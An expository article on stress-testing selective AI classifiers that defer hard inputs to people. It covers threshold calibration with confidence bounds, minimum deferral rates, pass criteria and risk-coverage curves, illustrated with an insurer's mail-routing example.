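# Stress-test datasets for AI reliability: checking whether a system defers when inputs are hard

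## What a selective system promises and what a stress test checks

Some AI systems decide only some of the cases they receive and leave the rest to someone else. For example, an insurer's mail room might receive a thousand documents a day. A classifier reads each document, proposes a category (claim, invoice, complaint or cancellation) and gives a confidence score. Documents with high scores go straight to the matching department, and staff read the others. The insurer requires that at most 5% of the documents the software routes on its own go to the wrong place.

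Engineers can check that limit on a sample of last month's mail using well-established statistical methods. It is harder to know whether the limit will hold for next month's mail, because a broker may start sending handwritten forms or a new product may bring letters unlike any the classifier has processed. A stress test deliberately gives the software such documents and records whether it sends more of them to staff or keeps routing them itself and gets them wrong.

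The screener is a *selective system*: a predictor $f$ joined to a rule that determines, for each input, whether to use the prediction or defer. *Deferral* means withholding an automatic decision and passing the case to a person or another system; papers also write abstention, rejection or escalation. The rule is usually a threshold $\lambda$ on a *confidence score* $s(x)$, the number by which the system ranks its inputs. If $s(x) \ge \lambda$ the system uses $f(x)$, and otherwise it defers. Two quantities then describe how it behaves on a stream of inputs $X$ with true answers $Y$:

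$$\text{coverage: } \phi(\lambda) = P(s(X) \ge \lambda)$$

$$\text{accepted error rate: } R(\lambda) = P(f(X) \ne Y \mid s(X) \ge \lambda)$$

Coverage is the share of inputs the system decides itself, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. The accepted error rate, which papers call selective risk, is the share of the system's own decisions that are wrong. When the threshold is so low that nothing goes to staff, the accepted error rate equals the *base error rate* $\mu$, the predictor's error rate on all inputs.

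A higher threshold usually lowers both the accepted error rate and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified about 93.5 percent of images correctly when it could not defer. With a target error rate of 5 percent, the system decided 96 percent of the test images and got 4.9 percent of those wrong. With a target of 1 percent, it decided 79 percent and got 0.9 percent of those wrong.

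How much a system reduces its error rate by deferring depends on its confidence score as well as its predictor. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, but it must rank likely mistakes lowest. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of network at 60 percent coverage. Ranking images by the network's largest output gave a 10 percent error rate on the accepted images. Ranking them by how much the output varied when random parts of the network were switched off gave an error rate of more than 20 percent.

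### Calibrating the threshold

To choose $\lambda$, the insurer needs a *calibration set*: labelled examples separate from the training data and from the test data. It also has to fix two numbers. The *error budget* $\alpha$ is the highest accepted error rate it will tolerate, here 5 percent. The *failure allowance* $\delta$ is the probability, over the draw of calibration data, with which the guarantee may fail, here 10 percent. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure for language models that answer questions, and it carries over to the mail room without change:

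1. Run the predictor on every calibration document, and record the confidence score and whether the prediction was right.
2. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, count the documents at or above it and the errors among them.
4. Turn the two counts into an upper confidence bound on the true accepted error rate.
5. Keep the lowest threshold whose bound is within $\alpha$. If none passes, return no threshold at all.

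(Dong and Shinnou score uncertainty instead of confidence, so in their version the largest threshold wins.) With invented counts for 1,000 calibration documents, the result might look like this:

| Threshold | Routed automatically | Wrong among them | Coverage | Observed accepted error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 36 | 80% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
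| 0.8 | 650 | 18 | 65% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The bound in the last column is the exact binomial one, which statisticians call Clopper–Pearson. For $x$ errors among $k$ accepted documents it is the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{k}{j} b^j (1-b)^{k-j} = \delta'.$$

$b$ is the largest true error rate at which so few errors would occur with probability $\delta'$. Testing four candidate thresholds gives four chances for one to pass by luck, so the procedure divides the failure allowance equally and uses $\delta' = 0.10/4 = 0.025$ for each. The lowest threshold that passes is 0.8, and with it the insurer's software will route about 65 percent of the mail.

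Many engineers would choose the threshold 0.7 because its observed error rate on the sample, 4.5 percent, looks fine. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often a threshold chosen this way meets its target. The paper's system uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and escalates a pair to a stronger model when the current one is unsure. A test on summaries set a target of 90 percent agreement with people and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. A threshold for GPT-4 picked from the observed error rate alone met the target in 47.5 percent of the runs. The paper's system, a cascade of three models with upper bounds, met it in 90.8 percent, at almost the same coverage (56 percent against 58).

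Jung and colleagues also give each threshold the full failure allowance $\delta$ instead of dividing it. They test thresholds from the strictest downward and stop at the first failure. In the mail-room example, this would lower the bound for the 0.7 threshold to 5.6 percent, which is still too high.

The guarantee applies to the calibration procedure as a whole. If the insurer repeated the procedure on many fresh calibration sets drawn from the same mail, at most one in ten would lead to a threshold whose true accepted error rate exceeds 5 percent. The guarantee does not cover any single document or any particular kind of document. It also does not keep the observed error rate below 5 percent every week. A *budget violation*, a test run in which the accepted error rate exceeds the budget, can happen by chance in a small test sample even if the threshold's true error rate is within the budget.

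Sometimes the procedure returns no threshold. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) work out when this is unavoidable. With 200 calibration examples, each score treated as a candidate threshold, and $\delta$ set to 10 percent, the exact bound can certify a 5 percent budget only if at least 149 accepted examples contain no errors. Hoeffding's bound, which is looser but commonly used, would need 1,520, more than the set contains. The procedure may therefore return no threshold only because the calibration set is too small.

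A system can meet any limit on its error rate by deferring every input. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a 2026 framework for AI in safety-critical work, finds that earlier methods maximise or report coverage, the share of inputs a system answers, but do not jointly guarantee coverage and the error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds both, on the grounds that only a minimum coverage rules out deferring everything. If a vendor's certificate doesn't guarantee a minimum, the buyer has to ask for the coverage separately.

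The idea of letting a classifier refuse is much older than these procedures. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between error and reject probabilities. When losses are assigned to errors and refusals, the rule refuses whenever the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss of refusing. This assumes the true probability of each answer is known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought guaranteed thresholds to deep networks, partly because they thought the loss from a refusal was too hard to quantify, using the example of an autopilot that disengages. *Learn then Test* (2021) extended the approach to other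 measures of error, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) added a bound on average loss for any loss that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes that restriction on the loss.

### Three promises that sound alike

These methods limit different quantities, and a figure of "5 percent" can belong to any of them.

The insurer's limit applies **per accepted case**: of the documents the software routes, at most 5 percent go astray. Other guarantees apply **per incoming case** and limit the accepted errors as a share of everything that arrived:

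$$M(\lambda) = P(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } s(X) \ge \lambda) = \phi(\lambda)\,R(\lambda).$$

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this measure for language models that may reply "I don't know". Their loss is one when the model answers wrongly and zero otherwise, so a model that never answers has no loss. They calibrate by choosing the lowest threshold for which (accepted errors + 1) / (calibration examples + 1) is at most $\alpha$. On the mail-room counts, a threshold of 0.7 gives 37/1,001, or 3.7 percent, and passes, although it failed the limit per accepted case.

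Under stress, the error rate per incoming case and the error rate per accepted case can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 handwritten forms arrive, and the software defers 900 and misroutes 40 of the 100 it keeps. Its errors amount to 4 percent of the incoming forms, which is within the limit, but 40 percent of its own decisions are wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, consider limits on both rates. They recommend the limit per incoming case when total harm must stay below a fixed amount, and the limit per accepted case when only low-risk cases should go through. A department that acts on whatever the software sends it is in the second situation. The limit per incoming case is also a poor test of reliability under stress, because a system can meet it by deferring enough cases, however bad its remaining decisions are.

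Raising the threshold can never increase accepted errors as a share of all cases, but it can increase errors as a share of accepted cases. If ten routed documents include one error and a stricter threshold removes five correct ones, the second rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) say in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that limiting that rate requires the more complex Learn then Test method because the rate does not fall steadily as the threshold rises.

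The guarantees also differ in strength. The basic rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues keeps the error rate within $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets, but an unlucky set can produce a higher rate. By itself, an average of at most 5 percent implies only that the true rate is below 50 percent with 90 percent probability. They therefore add procedures whose guarantees hold with high probability, as the guarantee for the threshold search above does.

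The guarantee in classic conformal prediction applies to a set of answers. The software returns several categories instead of one, say {claim, complaint}, and the set contains the true one at least 95 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates explain how to build the set. Each calibration document gets a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true category. The threshold is the value that about 95 percent of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new document, the set includes every category whose score, one minus the model's probability for that category, is no higher than the threshold.

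The conformal prediction literature uses "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the truth, but here it always means the share of inputs the system decides. The conformal guarantee does not carry over to a system that routes only the documents whose sets have a single member and defers on the rest. Of 1,000 documents, 50 may have sets that miss the truth. If 400 documents receive single-member sets and all 50 misses fall among them, 12.5 percent of the routed documents go to the wrong department, and the guarantee still holds.

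### Exchangeability

All these guarantees assume that the calibration and test examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. For the mail room, this means that tomorrow's document must come from the same distribution as the calibration documents. Updating the model after calibration breaks the assumption, just as a new kind of letter does. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem under exchangeability, but their proof treats the examples as independent draws, which is a slightly stronger assumption.

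A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or labels found in use and those in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where 95 percent of patients are adults. The same can happen in the mail room without any new type of document. Suppose the software misroutes 1 percent of the typed documents it accepts and 7 percent of the handwritten ones, and the calibration set contained equal numbers of each. The pooled rate is 4 percent, within budget. If handwriting grows to 90 percent of the accepted mail, the pooled rate rises to 6.4 percent, even though the rate for each kind of document is unchanged.

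The usual way to test a model cannot detect this. An engineer shuffles the labelled data, calibrates on one half and tests on the other. Shuffling makes the two halves exchangeable even if next month's mail will be different, so both have about the same share of handwritten mail and the threshold holds up. A good result confirms that the engineer implemented the bound correctly, but it doesn't show what happens when exchangeability fails, because the shuffle ensures that it holds.

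Zhou and Wang therefore also split the same data by group. They calibrate on recordings from some types of machine, or on pictures from some image generators, and test on the rest. The guarantees then fail more often in several settings, and in some the failure rate is well above the allowed level. They attribute this to the pooled certificate covering only the average over the calibration mixture, since new groups can contain a larger share of the cases whose failures that average hid.

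### Three kinds of hard input

Inputs can be hard for quite different reasons, and the right response is not the same for each.

Some hard inputs are **ambiguous**. A letter that reports water damage and complains about the last adjuster could reasonably count as a claim or a complaint. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes ambiguity rejection as deferring on inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where the outcome is uncertain even after a model has learned everything it can from the data. More training data of the same sort would not settle such cases.

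Other hard inputs are **unlike the system's training or calibration data**. The handwritten form belongs to an existing category, but neither dataset contained anything similar. Deferring on such inputs is called novelty rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

The remaining kind of input has **no correct answer among the available categories**. For example, a wedding invitation that reaches the mail room by mistake is not a claim, invoice, complaint or cancellation. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that a classifier always errs on such inputs because it can only choose from its listed categories. The base error rate on these inputs is therefore 100 percent, and the system should defer on all of them.

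A confidence score that works for ambiguous inputs can be useless for other hard inputs. For example, a simple classifier might separate two categories with a straight line and be more confident the farther an input lies from the line. An ambiguous input lies near the line and gets a low score. An input unlike anything in the training data may lie very far from the line, on either side, and get a very high score, so the system classifies it instead of deferring.

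Liang and colleagues argue that a system should defer when its prediction is likely to be wrong, whatever the cause, rather than whenever a detector flags an input as unfamiliar. Even a perfect detector would miss the classifier's errors on ordinary inputs, and a real one also flags some ordinary inputs that the classifier handles correctly. Staff then spend time on typed invoices that the software would have routed to the right department. Liang and colleagues keep the definitions of coverage and accepted error rate but compute both on the shifted inputs.

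### What the stress test measures

A stress test deliberately breaks exchangeability. The tester keeps the calibrated system's threshold fixed and runs the system on a *stress set*, a test set made harder than the calibration set or different from it. The guarantee no longer applies, so the tester has to measure whether the error rate stays within the budget. The result depends on how the confidence scores change. If the predictor makes more mistakes and the scores of those inputs fall below $\lambda$, coverage drops and the accepted error rate can stay near the budget. If the scores stay high instead, coverage hardly changes and the errors reach the departments.

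A fall in coverage alone does not show that the system defers well. The system may have deferred the documents it would have routed correctly and kept the others. It may also have deferred too few, since a harder set has a *minimum deferral rate*, the smallest share that any rule must defer to keep the accepted error rate within budget. A system that defers nearly everything would do well on any stress set, so the tester also needs a *control set* of ordinary or minimally altered inputs that the system should decide itself. The system's *deferral profile* describes how much it defers, which cases it defers, and what error remains, across the control and stress sets together.

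## What a good deferral profile looks like

A tester should write down what counts as a pass before collecting any hard documents, because once the results are in, it is too easy to pick whichever figure looks better, the accepted error rate or the coverage. The criteria also have to allow for how hard the stress set is, which the minimum deferral rate does. The tester can fix the formula for that rate in advance and fill in the predictor's base error rate once the set exists.

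### The least a system must defer

Suppose the insurer now has an error budget of 10 percent and a stress set of 1,000 handwritten forms. With deferral switched off, the predictor misroutes 400 of them, so $\mu$ is 40 percent. The software meets the budget with the fewest deferrals if it defers only forms that the predictor gets wrong. It has to defer 334 of these, which leaves 66 errors among the 666 forms it still decides, or 9.9 percent. Deferring only 300 would leave 100 errors among 700 forms, or 14.3 percent.

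The general formula follows from the law of total expectation. The base error rate is the average of the predictor's error rates on accepted and deferred cases, weighted by how many there are of each. With $d$ for the deferral rate, $R$ for the accepted error rate and $E$ for the predictor's error rate on the deferred cases,

$$\mu = (1-d)\,R + d\,E.$$

$E$ cannot exceed 1, and the budget requires $R \le \alpha$. Therefore $\mu \le (1-d)\,\alpha + d$, and solving for $d$ gives

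$$d \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For the insurer this is 0.30/0.90, or 33.3 percent. The same equation gives the lowest accepted error rate that a given deferral rate allows, $R \ge (\mu - d)/(1 - d)$. A system that defers only 20 percent of this stress set must err on at least 25 percent of the forms it accepts, so the tester can fail it on its deferral rate alone.

With a budget of 10 percent, the minimum rises with difficulty like this:

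| Base error rate | 10% or less | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral rate | 0% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 100% |

Stray wedding invitations, which have no correct category, belong in the last column.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves this floor for language models that produce structured output, such as a list of the people and places named in an article. Kotte then asks how much more than the floor a real system has to defer, and splits the answer into three parts:

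$$\text{necessary deferral} = \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha} + \text{dispersion gap} + \text{ranking gap}.$$

The dispersion gap arises when outputs can be partly right. A model that finds three of the four names in an article loses only part of the credit, so deferring that article removes less than one full error. Kotte gives an example with an average loss of 50 percent and a budget of 25 percent. If every output is either perfect or worthless, deferring a third of them can be enough. If the losses are spread evenly between zero and one, the system has to defer half, even with a perfect ranking. The gap is zero when answers are either right or wrong, as in the mail room.

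The ranking gap, which Kotte calls the "ordering gap", comes from the confidence score. It is zero if the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones at the threshold. If the score carries no information about errors, every accepted subset has the same expected error rate as the whole set, and only full deferral stays within the budget.

On CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles with the names marked, Kotte measured a base error of 24 percent for a model with 72 billion parameters and 42 percent for one with 3 billion. With an error budget of 10 percent, the minimum deferral rates are 15.6 and 35.6 percent. Choosing the larger model therefore lowers the minimum by 20 percentage points without any improvement to the confidence score.

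Kotte also checked the floor against 159 combinations of model, dataset and budget in which the base error exceeded the budget. Neither the certified systems nor an ideal rule given the errors in advance deferred less than the floor in any of them. The formula $1 - \alpha/\mu$, which might also seem natural, failed the same check because the ideal rule deferred less than that in 156 of the 159 combinations. For the insurer, this formula would give a minimum of 75 percent.

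The floor poorly predicts how much a real system will defer, however. In one of Kotte's runs, a 14-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions with a base error of 34 percent. With a budget of 15 percent, the floor was 22 percent and the system deferred 35 percent of the questions. Tightening the budget to 10 percent raised the floor only to 27 percent, but the system then deferred 99 percent. The upper confidence bound probably explains part of that jump, because a small group of accepted answers can satisfy it only if nearly all of them are correct.

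### Four systems on one stress set

Suppose four vendors offer the insurer the same predictor with different confidence scores and thresholds. Each runs its system on the 1,000 handwritten forms, 400 of which the predictor gets wrong.

| System | Forms deferred | Wrong among them | Accepted error rate | Errors caught | Deferrals needed | Excess over minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 340/900 = 37.8% | 15.0% | 60.0% | −23.3 points |
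| B | 980 | 399 | 1/20 = 5.0% | 99.8% | 40.7% | +64.7 points |
| C | 450 | 350 | 50/550 = 9.1% | 87.5% | 77.8% | +11.7 points |
| D | 450 | 180 | 220/550 = 40.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | +11.7 points |

"Errors caught" is the share of the predictor's 400 mistakes that the system withheld. "Deferrals needed" is the share of deferred forms on which the predictor was wrong. In the remaining deferrals, staff received forms that the predictor would have routed correctly. The last column is the deferral rate minus the 33.3 percent minimum.

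The insurer also runs a control set of 1,000 ordinary typed documents. The predictor would misroute 50 of them, or 5 percent, which is within the budget, so the minimum deferral rate is zero. System B defers 900 of these documents and system C defers 60.

System A defers too few forms to succeed. Even if it would have gotten all 100 deferred forms wrong, it would still have erred on 300 of the 900 it kept. System D defers as many forms as C but picks them at random, so the forms it keeps are as error-prone as the full set. Its excess over the minimum equals C's, and deferral rates alone would not distinguish the two.

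Each figure should be compared with chance. If a system defers at random, the share of errors it catches equals its deferral rate, and the share of its deferrals that were needed equals the base error rate. System B caught 99.8 percent of errors, the best figure in its column, but deferring 980 forms at random would catch about 98 percent. The share of its deferrals that were needed could not have been much above chance either, because at most 400 of the 980 could be mistakes.

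*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical system that classifies orthopaedic notes written in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The system defers a note if confidence is low, if the symptoms described do not support the predicted category, or if a language check signals a risk. On 5,000 held-out records, the classifier was right 71.5 percent of the time without deferral. With deferral, it decided 72.3 percent of the records and was right on 84.4 percent of those.

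These figures imply about 1,425 errors, of which the system accepted 564 and deferred the other 60 percent. Of its 1,385 deferrals, 62 percent were on records it would have got wrong, compared with 28.5 percent if it had deferred at random. The system therefore chose its deferrals well, though on ordinary records rather than a stress set. To keep errors among accepted records within a 10 percent budget, it would have had to defer at least 20.6 percent of all records. It deferred 27.7 percent and still erred on 15.6 percent of the records it accepted, so it deferred enough records to meet that budget, but too few of them were errors.

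Before counting deferrals, the tester has to decide what qualifies as one. Ali and colleagues treat "Unknown", their diagnostic category for notes with too little evidence, as an answer, separate from deferral. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a system that checks scientific claims against published evidence. The system can reply that there is not enough information, and it can also withhold that reply if its confidence is low. "Not enough information" can be a wrong answer, and it counts as a decision if the next step in the process acts on it.

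### Setting the pass criteria

The insurer could write its criteria like this:

1. On the stress set and on the control set, the accepted error rate is at most 10 percent.
2. The deferral rate rises from the control set to the stress set, and at each step in between if the stress set has several levels of difficulty.
3. On the stress set, the deferral rate is at most 15 points above the minimum.
4. The system defers at most 10 percent of the controls.

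Only system C meets all four criteria. Its deferral rate rises from 6 percent on the controls to 45 percent on the stress set, where 9.1 percent of the forms it accepts are wrong. With only 550 accepted forms, its true error rate could still be somewhat above 10 percent. On the controls, it is within budget whichever 60 documents it deferred, because at most 50 of the 940 it accepted can be wrong. System B meets the first criterion on the stress set and technically meets the second, since its deferral rate rises from 90 to 98 percent, but it fails the other two. Systems A and D fail the first criterion, and no result on the controls can make up for that.

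The insurer chose the limits of 15 points and 10 percent based mostly on how many documents its staff can read in a day.

The criteria set no minimum for aim, the share of deferrals that were needed, because the first and third criteria already imply one. A system that defers 450 forms can leave at most 55 errors among the 550 it accepts, so it must have caught at least 345 errors, and at least 77 percent of its deferrals were needed. Aim is more useful for understanding why a system failed. System A's aim of 60 percent is clearly better than chance, so its score contains some information and its threshold is far too low. System D's deferrals are no better than chance, and no threshold short of full deferral would bring its expected error rate within budget.

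The third criterion limits the excess over the minimum instead of the deferral rate itself, because deferral rates from different datasets aren't comparable. One of Kotte's comparisons greatly exaggerates the difference between methods for this reason. With a budget of 10 percent, three simple thresholds tuned without any guarantee deferred 85 to 87 percent of cases on average, while the certified systems deferred 7.5 percent. The 7.5 percent figure includes only settings in which certification succeeded. In Kotte's breakdown by task, every certificate at that budget comes from filling in JSON records, an easy task with a base error of about 3 percent and a minimum deferral rate of zero. The simple thresholds were applied to all eight datasets, for which the minimum averages about 38 percent. They did over-defer, as system B does, since their accepted error rate was only about 2 percent.

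### Is deferring everything a pass?

If the makers of system B raise its threshold a little further and it defers all 1,000 forms, it has accepted no decisions, so its accepted error rate is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Researchers use incompatible rules for a system that accepts nothing. Abdaljalil and colleagues define the error rate on accepted inputs only when coverage is above zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set the accuracy to zero, as if every decision had been wrong. A script that only counts budget violations would record none. Kotte reports such settings but does not count them as certified. Unless the tester chooses a rule beforehand, the verdict will depend on how the software handles this case.

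The argument for a pass is that full deferral is safe and is sometimes the only correct response. If no form in the stress set has a right category, the minimum deferral rate is 100 percent. Ambiguity can also make full deferral necessary, even at a much lower base error rate. Suppose each of the 1,000 forms has a 40 percent chance of being misclassified, and nothing on the form indicates whether it will be. The formula still gives a minimum of 33.3 percent, because it assumes that correct predictions can be told apart from wrong ones. No actual score could pick out the 600 correct predictions, so the system would have to defer every form to meet its error budget.

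In one of Kotte's experiments, deferring every case was at least better than the alternatives. Kotte moved systems to new material after calibration, for example from news articles to social media posts, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Thresholds fixed beforehand exceeded the 10 percent error budget in 14 of them. Kotte also tested a monitor that keeps a running upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and accepts a case only if its score clears a threshold whose bound is within the budget. The monitor deferred every case, so it stayed within the budget in all 16 combinations.

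The argument against a pass is that the result is almost uninformative, since a system whose confidence scores were stuck at zero because of a software fault would produce the same one. The minimum deferral rates in Kotte's 16 transfers ranged from 33 to 83 percent, so with a perfect ranking the software could have decided between 17 and 67 percent of the cases. The monitor's record on those transfers does not show whether it could recognise any of these cases. The evidence that it can accept cases at all comes from runs on easier material, which served as a control set. In those runs it accepted between 65 and 97 percent of cases and stayed within budget, though Kotte had raised the budget to 40 percent in some of them.

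Full deferral is also expensive, and how much that matters depends on the price of a mistake. If reading a form costs the insurer 1 unit and a misrouted form costs 10, deferring the whole stress set costs 1,000 units. System C costs 450 for its deferrals and 500 for its 50 errors, or 950, which is hardly better. If a misrouted form costs 20 units, system C's bill rises to 1,450 and full deferral is clearly cheaper. (All this assumes that staff route every deferred form correctly.)

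One in 11 of system C's decisions is wrong, so the break-even point is where a mistake costs 11 times as much as a review. Kotte recommends setting the error budget at the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error. By that rule, an insurer whose mistakes each cost as much as 20 reviews should have set a budget of 5 percent, which system C would have failed to meet. If full deferral looks better on a stress set, the budget may be too loose.

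For scientific claims, Abdaljalil and colleagues penalize endorsing an unsupported claim most, rejecting a supported one less, and abstaining not at all. Under these penalties alone, the optimal strategy is never to answer. To avoid this, they minimize the error rate subject to a constraint on coverage, and they evaluate systems by how the error rate changes with coverage instead of by the abstention rate alone.

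There is little reason to defer on every ordinary document. If each mistake carries a penalty of 10 units, deferring on all 1,000 controls gives a total penalty of 1,000 units, while system C's total is at most 560.

A system that defers on every input in a stress set can reasonably pass the error criterion if it also decides nearly all the controls, but its aim should be recorded as unmeasured. The excess criterion should then apply only if the tester has reason to think that a score could have separated the good predictions from the bad. Testing on a set of intermediate difficulty helps the tester find out. If that set has a base error rate of 20 percent, the minimum deferral rate is only 11 percent, and a system that still defers on everything is not distinguishing between cases.

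### Risk–coverage curves

The four systems' results each describe one threshold, while a *risk–coverage curve* covers every threshold. To draw it, the tester sorts the stress set from highest confidence to lowest, accepts the forms one at a time in that order, and plots the error rate among the accepted forms against the share accepted. A lower curve is better. At the right-hand end, the system accepts every form, so the curve reaches the base error rate.

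Rabanser and Papernot compare such curves with the best one possible for the same predictor. A perfect score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, so the system makes no errors until it runs out of correct predictions. After that every further case is a mistake. At coverage $c$ the lowest possible accepted error rate is therefore

$$R_{\min}(c) = \begin{cases} 0, & c \le 1-\mu \\[2pt] 1 - \dfrac{1-\mu}{c}, & c > 1-\mu. \end{cases}$$

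For the insurer's stress set, the lowest possible error rate among answered cases is zero up to 60 percent coverage, 25 percent at 80 percent coverage and 40 percent at full coverage. It reaches the 10 percent budget at 66.7 percent coverage, so the minimum deferral rate is 33.3 percent.

The selective classification gap is Rabanser and Papernot's term for the distance between a system's accepted error rate and the perfect curve at the same coverage. It measures the quality of the ranking at that coverage, and it can be small even for a system that fails badly. System A accepts 90 percent of the forms. The best possible error rate at that coverage is 33.3 percent, so its gap is 4.4 points. System C accepts 55 percent, where a perfect ranking would make no errors, and its gap is 9.1 points. System A has the smallest gap of the four systems, but its accepted error rate is nearly four times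 the budget.

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which is the accepted error rate averaged over every level of coverage. Smaller is better, but the area depends heavily on how hard the test set is. On the stress set, a score that ranks documents at random has a flat curve at 40 percent and an expected area of 0.40, while a score that ranks them perfectly has an area of 0.094. On the easier control set, a random score has an area of about 0.05, which is smaller than the area for a perfect ranking of the stress set.

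Subtracting the area under the perfect curve removes much of this distortion, and Rabanser and Papernot use that excess area in their experiments. They also discuss the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It avoids the bias towards accurate predictors but can rank systems differently from the area. Liang and colleagues also report partial areas, computed only over lower coverage levels, because medical and similar users care most about the highest-scoring cases. They warn that the curve depends on both the predictor and the score, so a comparison of two scores is fair only if the predictor stays the same.

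None of these areas depends on the threshold. If the makers of system C lower its threshold until it defers only 100 forms, the ranking, the curve and its area stay the same, but the accepted error rate rises from 9.1 percent to at least 33.3 percent.

This can also happen when nobody changes the threshold. Suppose handwriting raises the confidence score of every form in the stress set by 0.1. The forms stay in the same order, so the curve doesn't change. But with a threshold of 0.8, every form that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8 now goes straight to a department. The curve only shows that some threshold would have worked. The tester finds that threshold using the stress set's labels, whereas the insurer had to choose its own before any of those forms arrived.

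The remedy is to mark the deployed threshold on the curve and judge the system at that point. The rest of the curve helps explain a failure. If the curve drops below the budget at some useful level of coverage, the threshold is in the wrong place. If it never does, the problem is the score, the predictor, or forms that are too ambiguous for any score to rank.

A curve measured on ordinary data can't replace one measured on the stress set. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and found that the accuracy curve fell further below the perfect one as the corruption grew. The gap also widened on real data, when a cancer detection model received images from a different hospital system. The harder inputs caused more errors, which made the system depend more on its ranking, but they also made that ranking worse.

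### Why recalibrating confidence does not improve the ranking

Engineers who find confident mistakes in a stress test often try to recalibrate the confidence scores. Scores are *calibrated* if they match the frequency of correct answers, so that the predictor is right in 80 percent of the cases that score 0.8. Recalibration adjusts the scores after training to bring them closer to those frequencies. Despite the similar name, this is different from choosing a threshold on a calibration set.

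A calibrated score can be useless for deferral. If every form in the insurer's stress set gets a score of 0.6 and the predictor is right on 60 percent of them, the score is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to defer one form before another. If the score were instead 0.99 for every correct prediction and 0.98 for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

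Most recalibration methods pass each score through an increasing function $g$, which preserves the order of the scores. Accepting every case with a new score of at least $g(\lambda)$ therefore accepts the same cases as the old threshold $\lambda$ did, and the risk–coverage curve doesn't change. Recalibration of this kind could not let system C replace any of its 100 unneeded deferrals with one of the 50 errors it missed.

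Recalibrating the scores can still change the system's behaviour if the engineer leaves the threshold at its old value. Lowering all the scores of an overconfident system makes it defer more, which might bring system A closer to its budget. This would move the system along the same curve, just as raising the threshold would.

Some methods fall outside this argument. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, so the system has no basis for choosing among the tied cases. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for that reason. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the predictor's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This preserves the order of the cases when there are two categories, but can change it when there are three or more. In a three-category example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input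 has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher.

They argue that such swaps are very rare, since two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures and only if their outputs happen to match in a particular way. That is not fully convincing, because once the order has changed at one temperature it can stay changed over a wide range of higher ones. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score:

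- the largest output probability;
- the same probability after temperature scaling;
- a training method that relabels uncertain examples as it goes along;
- the average output of five separately trained networks, known as a deep ensemble.

Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration over the plain output probability but left the excess area largely unchanged. The relabelling method improved both slightly. The ensembles reduced the excess area most.

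The comparison for temperature scaling is clean because dividing the outputs by a constant never changes the predicted class, so the errors are the same before and after. The comparison is less clean for relabelling and averaging, which also change the predictions. Liang and colleagues warn about this situation, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods applied during training can affect accuracy and ranking together. Some of the gain from ensembles may therefore come from a better predictor.

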